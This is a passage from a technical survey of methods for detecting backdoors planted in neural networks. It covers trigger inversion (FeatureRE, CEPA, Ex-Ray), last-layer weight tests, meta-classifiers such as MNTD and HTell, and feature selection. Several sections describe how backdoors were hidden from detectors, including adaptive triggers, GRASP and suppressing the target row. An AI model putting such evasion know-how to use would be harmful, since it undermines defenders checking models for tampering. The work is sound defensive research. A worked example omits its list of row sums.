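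FeatureRE searches for two things at once. One is a small image-editing network F that can make any kind of change to a picture. The other is a mask m over the activations instead of the pixels. The search takes the activations a of a clean image and replaces the masked ones with t, the average values that F's edited images produce:

(1 − m)·a + m·t.

It then adjusts F and m so that the rest of the network assigns these mixed activations to the suspected target class. To avoid finding a solution in every model, the method requires the edited images to stay close to the originals and their masked activations to be nearly the same across images, and it limits the mask to about 5% of the activations. It flags the model if the network then assigns more than 80% of the images to the target class.

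The team trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each kind of trigger and tested them alongside 20 clean ones. ABS, one of the methods compared, looks for individual neurons that can switch the model's answer, then builds a pattern to activate them. The figures are percentages of models correctly classified as backdoored or clean, and 50% is chance.

| | Patch | Colour filter | Warping | Different for each image |
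|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95 | 83 | 78 | 58 |
| K-Arm | 100 | 50 | 73 | 55 |
| FeatureRE | 98 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

K-Arm detected every patch backdoor but missed all 20 filter backdoors. FeatureRE was only slightly less accurate than K-Arm on patches and did much better on everything else. Its detection accuracy fell to 65% against a backdoor that the team designed with knowledge of the method, although the model with that backdoor was also seven percentage points less accurate on clean images.

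Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, do without the image-editing network. Their method, CEPA, gives every clean image x its own small change δ_x, but requires all these changes to have nearly the same effect μ on the activations f(x). It minimises the average over x of

−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ·‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²

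where p_t is the probability the model gives to class t. The first term moves the images into class t, and the second makes the shifts in their activations agree. In a clean class, the search should produce a collection of unrelated adversarial examples that shift the activations in different directions. In a backdoored class, it should produce a large common shift.

At the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the size of the common shift gave the target class an anomaly index between 7.1 and 27.5 for four kinds of trigger, compared with 0.5 for a clean model. At the thirteenth layer, the method missed a faint chessboard pattern, and one of its two measures gave the clean model an index of 2.02, just over the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers, which would help catch missed backdoors but create more chances for a false alarm. The scan took about two hours for a model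 that takes twenty minutes to train. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector of the same kind and reports that it compared favourably with a range of published defences.

Some triggers have one part in an image and another in text. A model that answers questions about pictures might give the attacker's answer only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. A search through images alone will probably fail, because neither half of the trigger works without the other. TIJO, another TrojAI method, searches for both halves together. It searches for the visual half in the numbers that an object detector passes to the rest of the model, because the detector runs as a separate step and gradients can't easily be followed back to the pixels. It searches for the text half by trying different words, since words can't be changed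 by small amounts as pixels can. According to Reese and colleagues, TIJO raised the AUC on these backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Backdoors hidden by ordinary class features

A weak backdoor may not make its target class stand out. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that inversion in activation space relied too much on backdoor features that were easy to separate from ordinary ones. They therefore disturb the model's weights in the direction that most increases its errors, which tends to activate a hidden backdoor.

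*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) proposes a correction that can be added to many existing detectors. Suppose a detector scores each class by how easily it can alter images so that the classifier assigns them to that class. A clean class with very distinctive features might score 10. The target class might also score 10, with 6 coming from its ordinary features and 4 from the trigger. Neither class stands out, but if the detector could ignore ordinary features, the clean class would score 0 and the target class 4.

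Yang and colleagues prove that this works in a simple linear classifier, where each class's score is the product of the input and a weight vector. They assume that a clean class's weight vector is a combination of its training examples, and that the target class's weight vector also includes a poisoned example. If the search is limited to inputs at right angles to all the clean examples of a class, every clean class scores exactly zero. The target class still has a positive score, because part of the poisoned example points in a direction that the clean examples don't cover.

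In a real network, the method first uses about ten clean images per class to learn which activations identify that class. It then discourages the search from using them. For Neural Cleanse, with x′ as the stamped image, the defender minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ₁·|m| + λ₂·Σ C_t(x′).

The new term C_t measures how closely the activations of x′ align with the ordinary features of class t. It is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles or point in opposite directions.

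The team made the tests difficult by poisoning about as little of the training data as each attack needed, which was 0.1% for the patch. They ran each detector five times on 10 backdoored and 10 clean models. For a backdoored model, a correct answer had to include the right target class. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, with triggers that work on every class.

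| | Patch | Blended picture | Warping | Different for each image | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90 | 82 | 26 | 44 | 72 |
| With the correction | 100 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 70 |

The correction helped most with the triggers that Neural Cleanse wasn't designed for, but it didn't reduce false alarms here. Neural Cleanse flagged 28% of the clean models without the correction and 30% with it, both somewhat more than the 21% expected from the bell curve. On a dataset with 40 classes, the correction reduced the share of clean models flagged from 90% to 72%.

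Yang and colleagues got their best results by correcting MMBD, a detector that searches for the input with the largest gap between the highest class score and the next. The correction raised its detection rate from 66% to 96% on patches that worked on images from only one class, and lowered its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 14% to 4%. The corrected detector still found only 20% of warping backdoors restricted in the same way.

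In earlier tests, UNICORN, a successor to FeatureRE, detected 95% of patch backdoors when 5% of the training data was poisoned. When only 0.1% was poisoned, it detected 54% and flagged nearly half of the clean models.

### Natural triggers and false alarms

Inversion can also find a small trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. For one clean model, ABS produced a pattern resembling deer antlers that made the model classify images as "deer". This is the kind of natural trigger that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues also count universal adversarial perturbations as natural backdoors. Each of these is a single pattern that makes a clean model misclassify many images.

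An inversion method that looks only for a small pattern that works as a trigger will raise a false alarm in such cases. Natural triggers were especially common in TrojAI's second round, where the organisers had not trained the models to resist adversarial examples. Existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models among TrojAI's image classifiers.

In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues try to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones with a method called Ex-Ray. They reason that a natural trigger for "deer" works because it contains something that distinguishes deer from other animals, whereas a planted trigger works because of something unrelated to deer. Reconstructed triggers often look like noise, so Ex-Ray makes the comparison in the network's activations.

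Suppose an inversion method has found a pattern that turns cats into deer. Ex-Ray then does the following:

1. It finds the smallest set of activations that separates real cats from real deer. Swapping these activations between a cat image and a deer image has to make the model call the cat a deer and the deer a cat.
2. It does the same for cats and cats stamped with the reconstructed trigger.
3. It compares the two sets. If they overlap heavily, it treats the trigger as natural. If they don't, it checks whether either set can do the other's job, and flags the model if not.

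Each set is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per group of neurons, so the method can also swap activations partially. Suppose the list for cats and deer is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with the list (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) falls entirely within it and would count as natural. A trigger with the list (0, 0, 0.2, 1, 1) overlaps it by only 0.2 out of a possible 2.2, which suggests that someone planted it.

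The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can make the classifier label a cat as a deer by hiding cat features, without adding any deer features. A one-way comparison would check only for deer features, so it would produce a false alarm.

On the training sets from TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of the false positives that ABS produced but increased false negatives by up to 30%. On the hidden test sets, it raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round, from 0.82 to 0.90 in the third and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth. It added about a minute and a half to a scan that took five and a half minutes without it.

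Liu and colleagues also tried triggers cut from a photograph of a dog, with "dog" as the target class. Ex-Ray detected all ten backdoored models when the patch was small, but only five of ten at the largest size. At that size, the patch also made models with no backdoor classify 70% of images as "dog". It's hard to say whether a detector should flag the backdoored models in that case, since the attacker had planted a behaviour that clean models mostly showed anyway.

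### Does it matter whether somebody planted it?

The origin of a trigger may not matter much when deciding whether a model is safe to use. Reese and colleagues note that attackers could exploit natural triggers as they do planted ones, and that some of the programme's methods could help find and fix such flaws. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument about the clean classes that Neural Cleanse had flagged. These classes were easier to attack than the others, and retraining the model to resist the patterns reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

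Whether the trigger was planted or learned naturally matters more when the defender decides what to do next. A planted backdoor means somebody tampered with the model or its data, so the defender has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier. A natural trigger calls for better training data or more robust training. Switching suppliers may not help, because another untampered model trained on similar photographs could have learned the same shortcut.

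False alarms also make warnings harder to act on. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models have a patch backdoor. At the detection and false positive rates that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the original Neural Cleanse would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 277 of the 990 clean ones. Only 3% of its warnings would be for models with a planted backdoor, compared with about 19% for the corrected MMBD. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would discard many with no planted backdoor, though some of those might be worth repairing.

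Ex-Ray can reduce this problem but not remove it, because a planted trigger may also be an ordinary feature of the target class, like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues added to cat photographs.

### How inversion performed in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Inversion needed far more computation than statistical analysis of the weights, but was more powerful. The table gives the AUC three teams achieved with it on image classifiers.

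| | June 2020 | August 2020 | December 2020 | February 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | – |
| SRI International | – | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Indiana University | – | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 | – |

The Purdue and SRI results are good and fairly steady, but Indiana's are much lower, so the results depend heavily on how a team carries out the search. The programme also reports perfect scores for "inversion" on game-playing agents, but that detector measured how the agents' decisions responded to small changes in their observations and didn't reconstruct a trigger. The image rounds are therefore better evidence for inversion itself. Even in those rounds, the teams could tune their detectors on labelled models built for the same round, which someone with a single downloaded model can't do.

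According to Reese and colleagues, inversion works best when the trigger is consistent and has a small effect in the activations. It works less well when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. In *Neural Cleanse*, for example, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers for one road-sign class, and a single scan found only one of them. They had to scan and repair the model three times before every trigger's success rate fell below 5%.

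The search also needs a gradient to follow. The Indiana team found that a backdoored model's output often changes little when the trigger is slightly wrong, so even a rough guess has some effect and the search can improve on it. They then showed that GRASP, an attack designed to remove this advantage, could evade gradient-based detectors. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model is clean, or provide the guarantees that certified detection aims to give.

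## Judging a model from its weights and outputs with expert-specified features

Trigger inversion gives a defender a pattern to inspect, but the search can take hours for one model. Other detectors measure the whole model and return a score without recovering a trigger. Each measurement is a feature, such as the sum of one row of weights. An expert-specified feature is one that somebody chose in advance, using knowledge of how a backdoor should affect the model's weights or outputs.

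### A heavy row in the last layer

One of the simplest features comes from the last layer, which has one row of weights w_i for each class i. The score for class i is w_i · z, usually plus a constant, where z is the vector of the previous layer's activations. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that a backdoor makes the sum of the weights in the target class's row unusually large.

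Their argument follows what training does to each row. After an example with activations z, training changes row i by

η · (y_i − p_i) · z

where η is a small step size and p_i is the probability the model gave to class i. y_i is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is positive only for the row that matches the label. In most image classifiers z can't be negative, because the layer before replaces negative values with zero. Each example therefore raises the sum of its own class's row and lowers the others.

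Suppose a stop sign has the activations (3, 0, 0) and the sticker adds (0, 0, 2). The poisoned example then has the activations (3, 0, 2) and the label "speed limit". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the speed-limit row changes by 0.1 × 0.8 × (3, 0, 2) = (0.24, 0, 0.16), so its sum rises by 0.4. If the trigger is universal, meaning that it has to work on every class, stickered warning signs also raise this sum in the same way. Images of every class therefore raise the target row's sum, while only images of its own class raise any other row's sum.

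To decide whether the heaviest row is too heavy, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, which checks a small sample for a single outlier:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Take a model with ten classes and these row sums:

The gap between the two largest sums is 4.6 − 2.5 = 2.1 and the range is 4.6 − 1.8 = 2.8, so Q = 0.75. This exceeds the critical value for ten measurements, about 0.47 at 95% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the target. If the largest sum were 2.8, Q would be 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3 and the model would pass. Row averages give the same Q as row sums because every row has the same length.

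The test needs no images and almost no computation. Fields and colleagues tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, the test missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 9%, the test missed 2% of these models according to the paper's text, but 16% according to its table. On road signs, the test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error.

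The test missed a backdoored model that estimated people's ages. The backdoor had raised the target row's average weight there too, but that average had been unusually low to begin with, so the change was visible only by comparison with the clean original. The team also trained backdoored models while holding the target row's average down. This hid the row from the test, but accuracy on clean road signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and many of the row's weights had nearly the same small negative value.

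### Where the row sum fails

The row-sum test has done much worse on a wider range of models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. It found the right target class in 57.8% of the backdoored models and flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own detector, but they did retune the row-sum test's threshold for each dataset and network design. Its performance still varied widely with network design. In a test with eight patch triggers, it caught every backdoored GoogLeNet and none of the backdoored PreactResNet-18 models.

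*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which comes from an overlapping team, offers an explanation. Write the activations of a triggered image as z + δ, where δ is the change the trigger makes. The target class t then beats another class j by

(w_t − w_j)·z + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j)

where b is the constant added to each class's score. The first term is the ordinary comparison between the classes, which a stop sign's own features would normally make negative. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can arrange this with larger weights in the target row, with weights that line up better with δ, or with a larger constant b_t, and only the first of these reliably shows up in the row sum.

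The paper finds all of this in practice. In one ResNet-18, the target class had an ordinary median weight but the largest constant. In two PreactResNet-18 models, the target row had a long tail of low weights, which pulled its centre down. The paper's detector, DFBScanner, therefore scores each class on several measurements of its weights and constant, and compares the result with a profile of clean models. It detected 97.2% of backdoored models, flagged 0.95% of clean ones and took about a millisecond per model. The drawback is that somebody has to work out beforehand which measurements are informative, which is easier with examples of backdoored models.

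### Statistics from every layer

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley went further in this direction for TrojAI. They measured every layer instead of only the last one and let a learned classifier decide what the measurements meant. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, they calculated:

- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights, and how lopsided and heavy-tailed their distribution was
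- several norms, which measure the overall size of the weight matrix
- the largest singular values, which show how strongly the matrix stretches its input along its main directions
- the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, is low when a few directions dominate. A matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 16 / 4 = 4. If a backdoor strengthened one direction so that the values became 4, 2, 2 and 2, the stable rank would fall to 28 / 16 = 1.75. These statistics are also easier to compare between models than individual weights are, because reordering the neurons in a layer moves the weights but changes neither the statistics nor what the network computes.

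The features then go into a random forest or boosted trees. Both combine many small decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the stable rank of layer 5 is below 2. A random forest combines the trees' predictions by majority vote, while in boosting each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods are trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored. ICSI used standard measures from statistics and linear algebra as features, whereas other TrojAI teams selected individual weights by statistical score or trained a network to replace the hand-chosen statistics.

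| TrojAI round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Game-playing agents, first | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents, second | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection, second | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy penalises a detector for being confident and wrong. A detector that gave every model a 50% probability of being backdoored would score 0.69. In the third malware round, ICSI's detector ranked models better than chance but scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than giving 50% every time. A buyer who relied on them would have confidently trusted some backdoored models or rejected some clean ones.

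The detector achieved near-perfect results in two malware rounds but did not do well in the third. It processed all the models in a round in under an hour, except in the object-detection round, which took 34 hours because of the number of features and singular values.

A high score from these detectors is also harder to act on than a reconstructed trigger, because the score is only a probability and doesn't demonstrate that the model misbehaves. Another TrojAI team suggested using weight statistics to screen large numbers of models and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

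### Are backdoors harder to find in larger models?

The ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They argue that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that add up when the trigger appears, while a small network needs fewer, larger changes, which are easier to detect. If they are right, the difficulty depends on spare capacity, and a backdoor would be hardest to detect in an oversized network trained on a simple task.

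The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the trend. A larger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. Architectures also differ in ways unrelated to size. For example, backdoors may leave clearer traces in ResNets than in VGG networks.

Yu and colleagues ran a test that avoids some of these problems, using three sizes of ResNet and 48 backdoored models of each size. Their row-sum test, which reduces any model to a single number, detected 37 of the backdoored 18-layer models, 42 of the 34-layer models and 36 of the 50-layer models, so detection did not decline steadily as the networks grew. The experiment covers only one family of networks, and the test uses only the last layer, but the results are consistent with the possibility that part of ICSI's trend came from the growing number of features.

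### Detectors that learn which questions to ask

A customer who uses a model through a web service can't inspect its weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a detector called MNTD for this situation. It sends the suspect model ten inputs and uses the outputs to classify whether the model has a trojan. It does this with a meta-classifier, which is a classifier whose inputs describe other classifiers.

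The defender needs a small clean dataset for the same task, and Xu and colleagues used 2% of the original training data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, choose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency at random, along with the target class and the share of poisoned data.
2. Start with ten inputs of random noise and feed them to every model. If the task has ten classes, each model returns 100 numbers. Train a small neural network to tell from these numbers whether the model is backdoored, and adjust the ten inputs at the same time so that the answers become more revealing.
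3. Send the finished inputs to the suspect model and pass its answers to the small network.

Adjusting the inputs in the second step requires gradients only through models the defender trained, so the defender needs just ten queries to the suspect model. The defender's models can also be less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10, the defender's clean models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for those under test.

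Xu and colleagues also tried a version that learned only from clean models and flagged any model that looked different from them. The table gives the AUC of both versions for backdoors triggered by a patch or its equivalent in sound, text or meter readings.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken commands | Electricity use | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored examples | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
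| Clean examples only | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 or less |

Without backdoored examples, the detector was close to useless on three of the five tasks. In the full version, expert knowledge goes into choosing the backdoors used for training instead of choosing the feature. The team reports that the detector also recognised some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, but a defender would have to check this again for each new kind.

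The electricity and film-review models have only two classes, which rules out any test that looks for one odd class among many. With two row sums, for instance, the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1. A meta-classifier still works because it compares a model with other models.

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoored image classifiers from their outputs on up to ten optimised images. For each test, Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks, half of them backdoored, and optimised the images together with a simple detector that classified each network from its outputs. The test networks had triggers that the detector had never seen. With ten optimised images, the AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on a harder dataset with 200 classes. With ten images of random noise, it was 0.59 and 0.54, so most of the detector's performance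 came from optimising the images. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each optimised image becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network reacts to some part of it.

Checking one road-sign network took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for a search modelled on Neural Cleanse. But performance fell when the practice models differed from the model being checked. Patterns optimised on 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5-by-5 triggers, and were also somewhat less accurate on other families of networks. Ideally, a defender would train a new collection of models for every task and design, but this is a lot of work for defenders who use downloaded models to avoid training their own.

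### Feeding noise to the last layers

Kolouri and colleagues learned little from random images, but random activations turn out to be more useful. Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, feeds noise directly into the head, the last part of the model, which turns activations into class scores. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of activations that the head assigns to the target class, so random points should land there too often. HTell averages each class's probability over the random points and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. For one network design, it uses a measure that gives more weight to occasional strong responses.

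For a head with a single layer, there is a close connection to the row sum. If each activation is a random number between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5, so the average score of class i is

0.5 × (sum of row i) + b_i.

In the ten-class example, the heavy row would have an average score of 2.3 and the others between 0.9 and 1.25. If the constants are equal and we ignore the variation between random points, the target class would get about 27% of the probability instead of 10%. HTell can therefore detect a heavy row, but it also responds to a large constant, which the row-sum test ignores. Scores for individual points vary around the average, and they vary more when a row has large weights of either sign, so HTell can also pick out a row with an ordinary sum.

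On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, HTell found the right target class in 99.0% of the backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. It was somewhat weaker when attackers had poisoned little of the data. In the test with three sizes of ResNet, it found all 48 backdoors when 10% of the data was poisoned and 43 of 48 when 1% was. At the overall rates, a buyer with 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, would get about 10 correct warnings and 21 false ones. That is a better ratio of correct to false warnings than any of the inversion methods would give in the same example, although the tests used different models.

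Yu and colleagues describe HTell as data-free because checking a model requires no images, but setting up the method requires images to train other models. The team trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of noise, the measure and the threshold for each network design. They trained the models for the main test with the same toolkit, mostly at its default settings, so the threshold may fit less well on a model that its supplier trained differently. The defender must also be able to run the head separately, which a web service wouldn't normally allow.

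### Counting an object detector's raw predictions

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and classifies each one. It produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, then discards the duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the candidates before the duplicates are discarded. A clean model tends to predict classes about as often as they occurred in its training data. A backdoored model predicts some classes more or less often than that, even on pictures without a trigger.

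Their method, DistScan, counts the predicted classes over a set of clean images and compares the shares P with the shares R in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ R·ln(R/M), where M = (P + R)/2.

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the training data contained 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. If the model's raw predictions are 35% people, 25% cars and 40% dogs, the divergence is about 0.025. Whether that is suspicious depends on how large the divergence usually is for clean models.

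DistScan correctly classified an average of 97% of 288 models as clean or backdoored when triggers affected every object in a scene. A trigger-inversion method designed for object detectors flagged none of the backdoored models, because it searches for a local trigger that turns one class into another. Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the test models, so 97% is a best case. DistScan's mean AUC on further attacks and network designs was 0.87.

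The results also depended on small choices. With one kind of detector, accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68% when the method used whole scenes instead of cropped pictures of single objects. On another dataset, raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 had a similar effect. DistScan doesn't need the weights, but it needs clean images, the raw predictions and the class frequencies of the training data. The class frequencies would usually come from the supplier, whom the defender has no particular reason to trust.

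### Ordering a model to test its supplier

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is the content of a natural image rather than a pattern added to it. For example, a supplier could add photographs of lorries labelled "cat" to the training data, and the model would then call any lorry a cat. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer-protection authority test for such backdoors by posing as a customer. The authority orders a model from a training service, specifying the data and the training recipe, and then checks whether the model it receives was trained as specified.

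Training involves randomness, so even an honest supplier's model would differ from one the authority had trained itself. To find out how much variation is normal, the authority trains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors of its own choosing. It measures the distance between two models by giving both the same images and comparing their class scores. The delivered model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority sets the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models. The backdoored reference models don't have to contain the supplier's backdoor.

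Berta and colleagues report J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The method's best J was 0.86 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to 26 correct verdicts on 28 models. K-Arm, the inversion method from TrojAI, scored 0.36. When the authority also asked for adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs, the new method reached 1.00 and K-Arm fell to zero or slightly below. The researchers picked the distance measure after comparing many on some of the same models, which inflates these figures. But the method also gave perfect separation on two of three other network designs, and a J of up to 0.93 on the third.

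Many of the backdoored models also tended to assign unfamiliar images unrelated to the backdoor to the poisoned class. This resembles the enlarged region that HTell is designed to detect. It wouldn't be enough to identify a backdoored model, because clean models also assigned far more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others.

This method needs far fewer example models than MNTD or HTell, but it needs more information about how the suspect model was trained. The authority must have the complete clean training set and know the training procedure, including the network design.

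## Filter methods for choosing features and the signals they miss

Layer-by-layer statistics like ICSI's can run to thousands of features, and a medium-sized image classifier has about ten million weights. Most of these are irrelevant to whether the model has a backdoor, and a detector that used them all would probably overfit. An expert can choose which features to keep, as with the row sum, or an algorithm can select those that best separate known clean models from known backdoored ones.

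Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, divide these algorithms into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter method scores each feature by its statistical relation to the label and keeps those with the highest scores, before anyone trains the final detector. Filters are fast, and any kind of detector can use the features they select.

A wrapper method trains the detector on one subset of features after another and keeps the subset that works best. Thirty features already have about a billion subsets, so wrappers usually test only some of them. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one that matters least. Even forward selection has to train 9,955 detectors to choose 10 features out of 1,000.

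An embedded method selects features in the course of training. LASSO, for example, fits a linear function by minimising

(1/n) Σ ½(w·x_i + b − y_i)² + λ Σ |w_k|

where x_i holds the features of example i and y_i is its label. The second term penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, which drops those features. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead, so it shrinks them but rarely removes any. The random forests that ICSI used are also embedded selectors, because each tree uses only the features it splits on.

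### Scoring one feature at a time

Suppose a collection contains 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, and the feature is whether layer 5 has a stable rank below 2. This is true of 60 backdoored models and 40 clean ones. The table gives the feature's score under five common filter methods.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | average of (x − x̄)² | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (O − E)² / E | 8.0 |
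| ANOVA F ratio | [Σ n_k(x̄_k − x̄)² / (K − 1)] / [Σ (x − x̄_k)² / (N − K)] | 8.25 |
| Mutual information | Σ P(x, y) · log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] | 0.029 bits |
| Distance of the AUC from 0.5 | AUC − 0.5, ignoring the sign | 0.10 |

Variance ignores the labels. It can remove a feature that hardly changes between models, but a coin toss would also score 0.25.

Chi-squared compares the observed counts with the counts we would expect if the feature and the label were unrelated. Here the expected count is 50 for each of the four combinations, and every observed count differs from it by 10, so the score is 4 × 10²/50 = 8.

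The F ratio for a feature divides the variation between the class averages by the variation within the classes. It is close to zero if the feature has the same average in backdoored and clean models, even if its values are much more spread out in the backdoored ones.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. A balanced yes-or-no label has one bit of uncertainty, and this feature removes about 3% of it. The score can detect any kind of dependence, including a difference in spread. However, it requires estimating the probabilities, which Guyon and Elisseeff note is hardest for continuous features.

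The last score, AUC, measures how well the feature works alone as a detector, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.2 is as useful as 0.8 because the detector can reverse the feature's direction.

All five scores can select the same evidence several times, such as both the sum and the average of a row of weights. The mRMR method (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) corrects for this by choosing features one at a time. Liu and Ditzler (2021), in *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection*, give its score for a candidate F_i as

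I(F_i; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(F_i; F_j)

where I is mutual information, Y is the label and the sum runs over the set S of features already chosen. Suppose the row sum, recorded as high or low, carries 0.30 bits about the label, and mRMR has chosen it first. The row average also carries 0.30 bits but shares a full bit with the row sum, so it scores −0.70. The stable-rank feature carries only 0.029 bits, but if it shares just 0.01 bits with the row sum it scores 0.019 and comes next.

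Removing overlapping features doesn't always help. If two measurements respond to a backdoor with independent errors, mRMR will treat them as partly redundant, but Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2.

### Features that are informative only in combination

Some features say nothing about the label individually but determine it together. Guyon and Elisseeff's example is based on XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let a model be backdoored exactly when they differ:

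| X₁ | X₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | clean |
| 0 | 1 | backdoored |
| 1 | 0 | backdoored |
| 1 | 1 | clean |

Whether X₁ is 0 or 1, half the models are backdoored. Knowing X₁ therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the label, and I(X₁; Y) = 0. The same is true of X₂. Knowing both bits leaves no uncertainty, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Chi-squared and the F ratio are also zero for each bit, the AUC is 0.5, and the variance is that of any fair bit. A filter that scores one feature at a time can't distinguish this pair from noise.

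Weaker versions of this problem arise unintentionally in neural networks. In a network that replaces negative activations with zero, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. A backdoor may therefore depend on the product of two weights, even though the size of either weight alone is of little use for detecting it.

Hiding a signal completely in this way requires an exact balance. If X₂ is 1 in 60% of models instead of 50%, then 60% of the models with X₁ = 0 are backdoored, compared with 40% of those with X₁ = 1. X₁ then carries 0.029 bits, as much as the stable-rank feature, so a filter could detect it.

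mRMR doesn't help with an exact XOR, because the relevance of each bit is still zero. Joint mutual information, another score that Liu and Ditzler describe, adds up I(F_i, F_j; Y) over the features already chosen. Once X₁ is in the set, X₂ contributes a full bit. But the search normally begins with the best single feature, so X₁ has to get in by luck first. Forward selection with a wrapper has the same difficulty. Backward elimination can find the pair, since accuracy falls when either bit is removed, but it has to start by training a detector on every feature.

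Testing all pairs directly would find X₁ and X₂, but ten million weights form about 50 trillion pairs. The Relief family of filters avoids this search by comparing similar examples. Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, describe the original algorithm:

1. Start every feature's score W at zero.
2. Pick an example R. Find its nearest hit H, the most similar example with the same label, and its nearest miss M, the most similar example with the other label.
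3. For each feature A, change the score by [diff(A, R, M) − diff(A, R, H)]/m, where m is the number of examples picked in all.
4. Repeat for the other examples.

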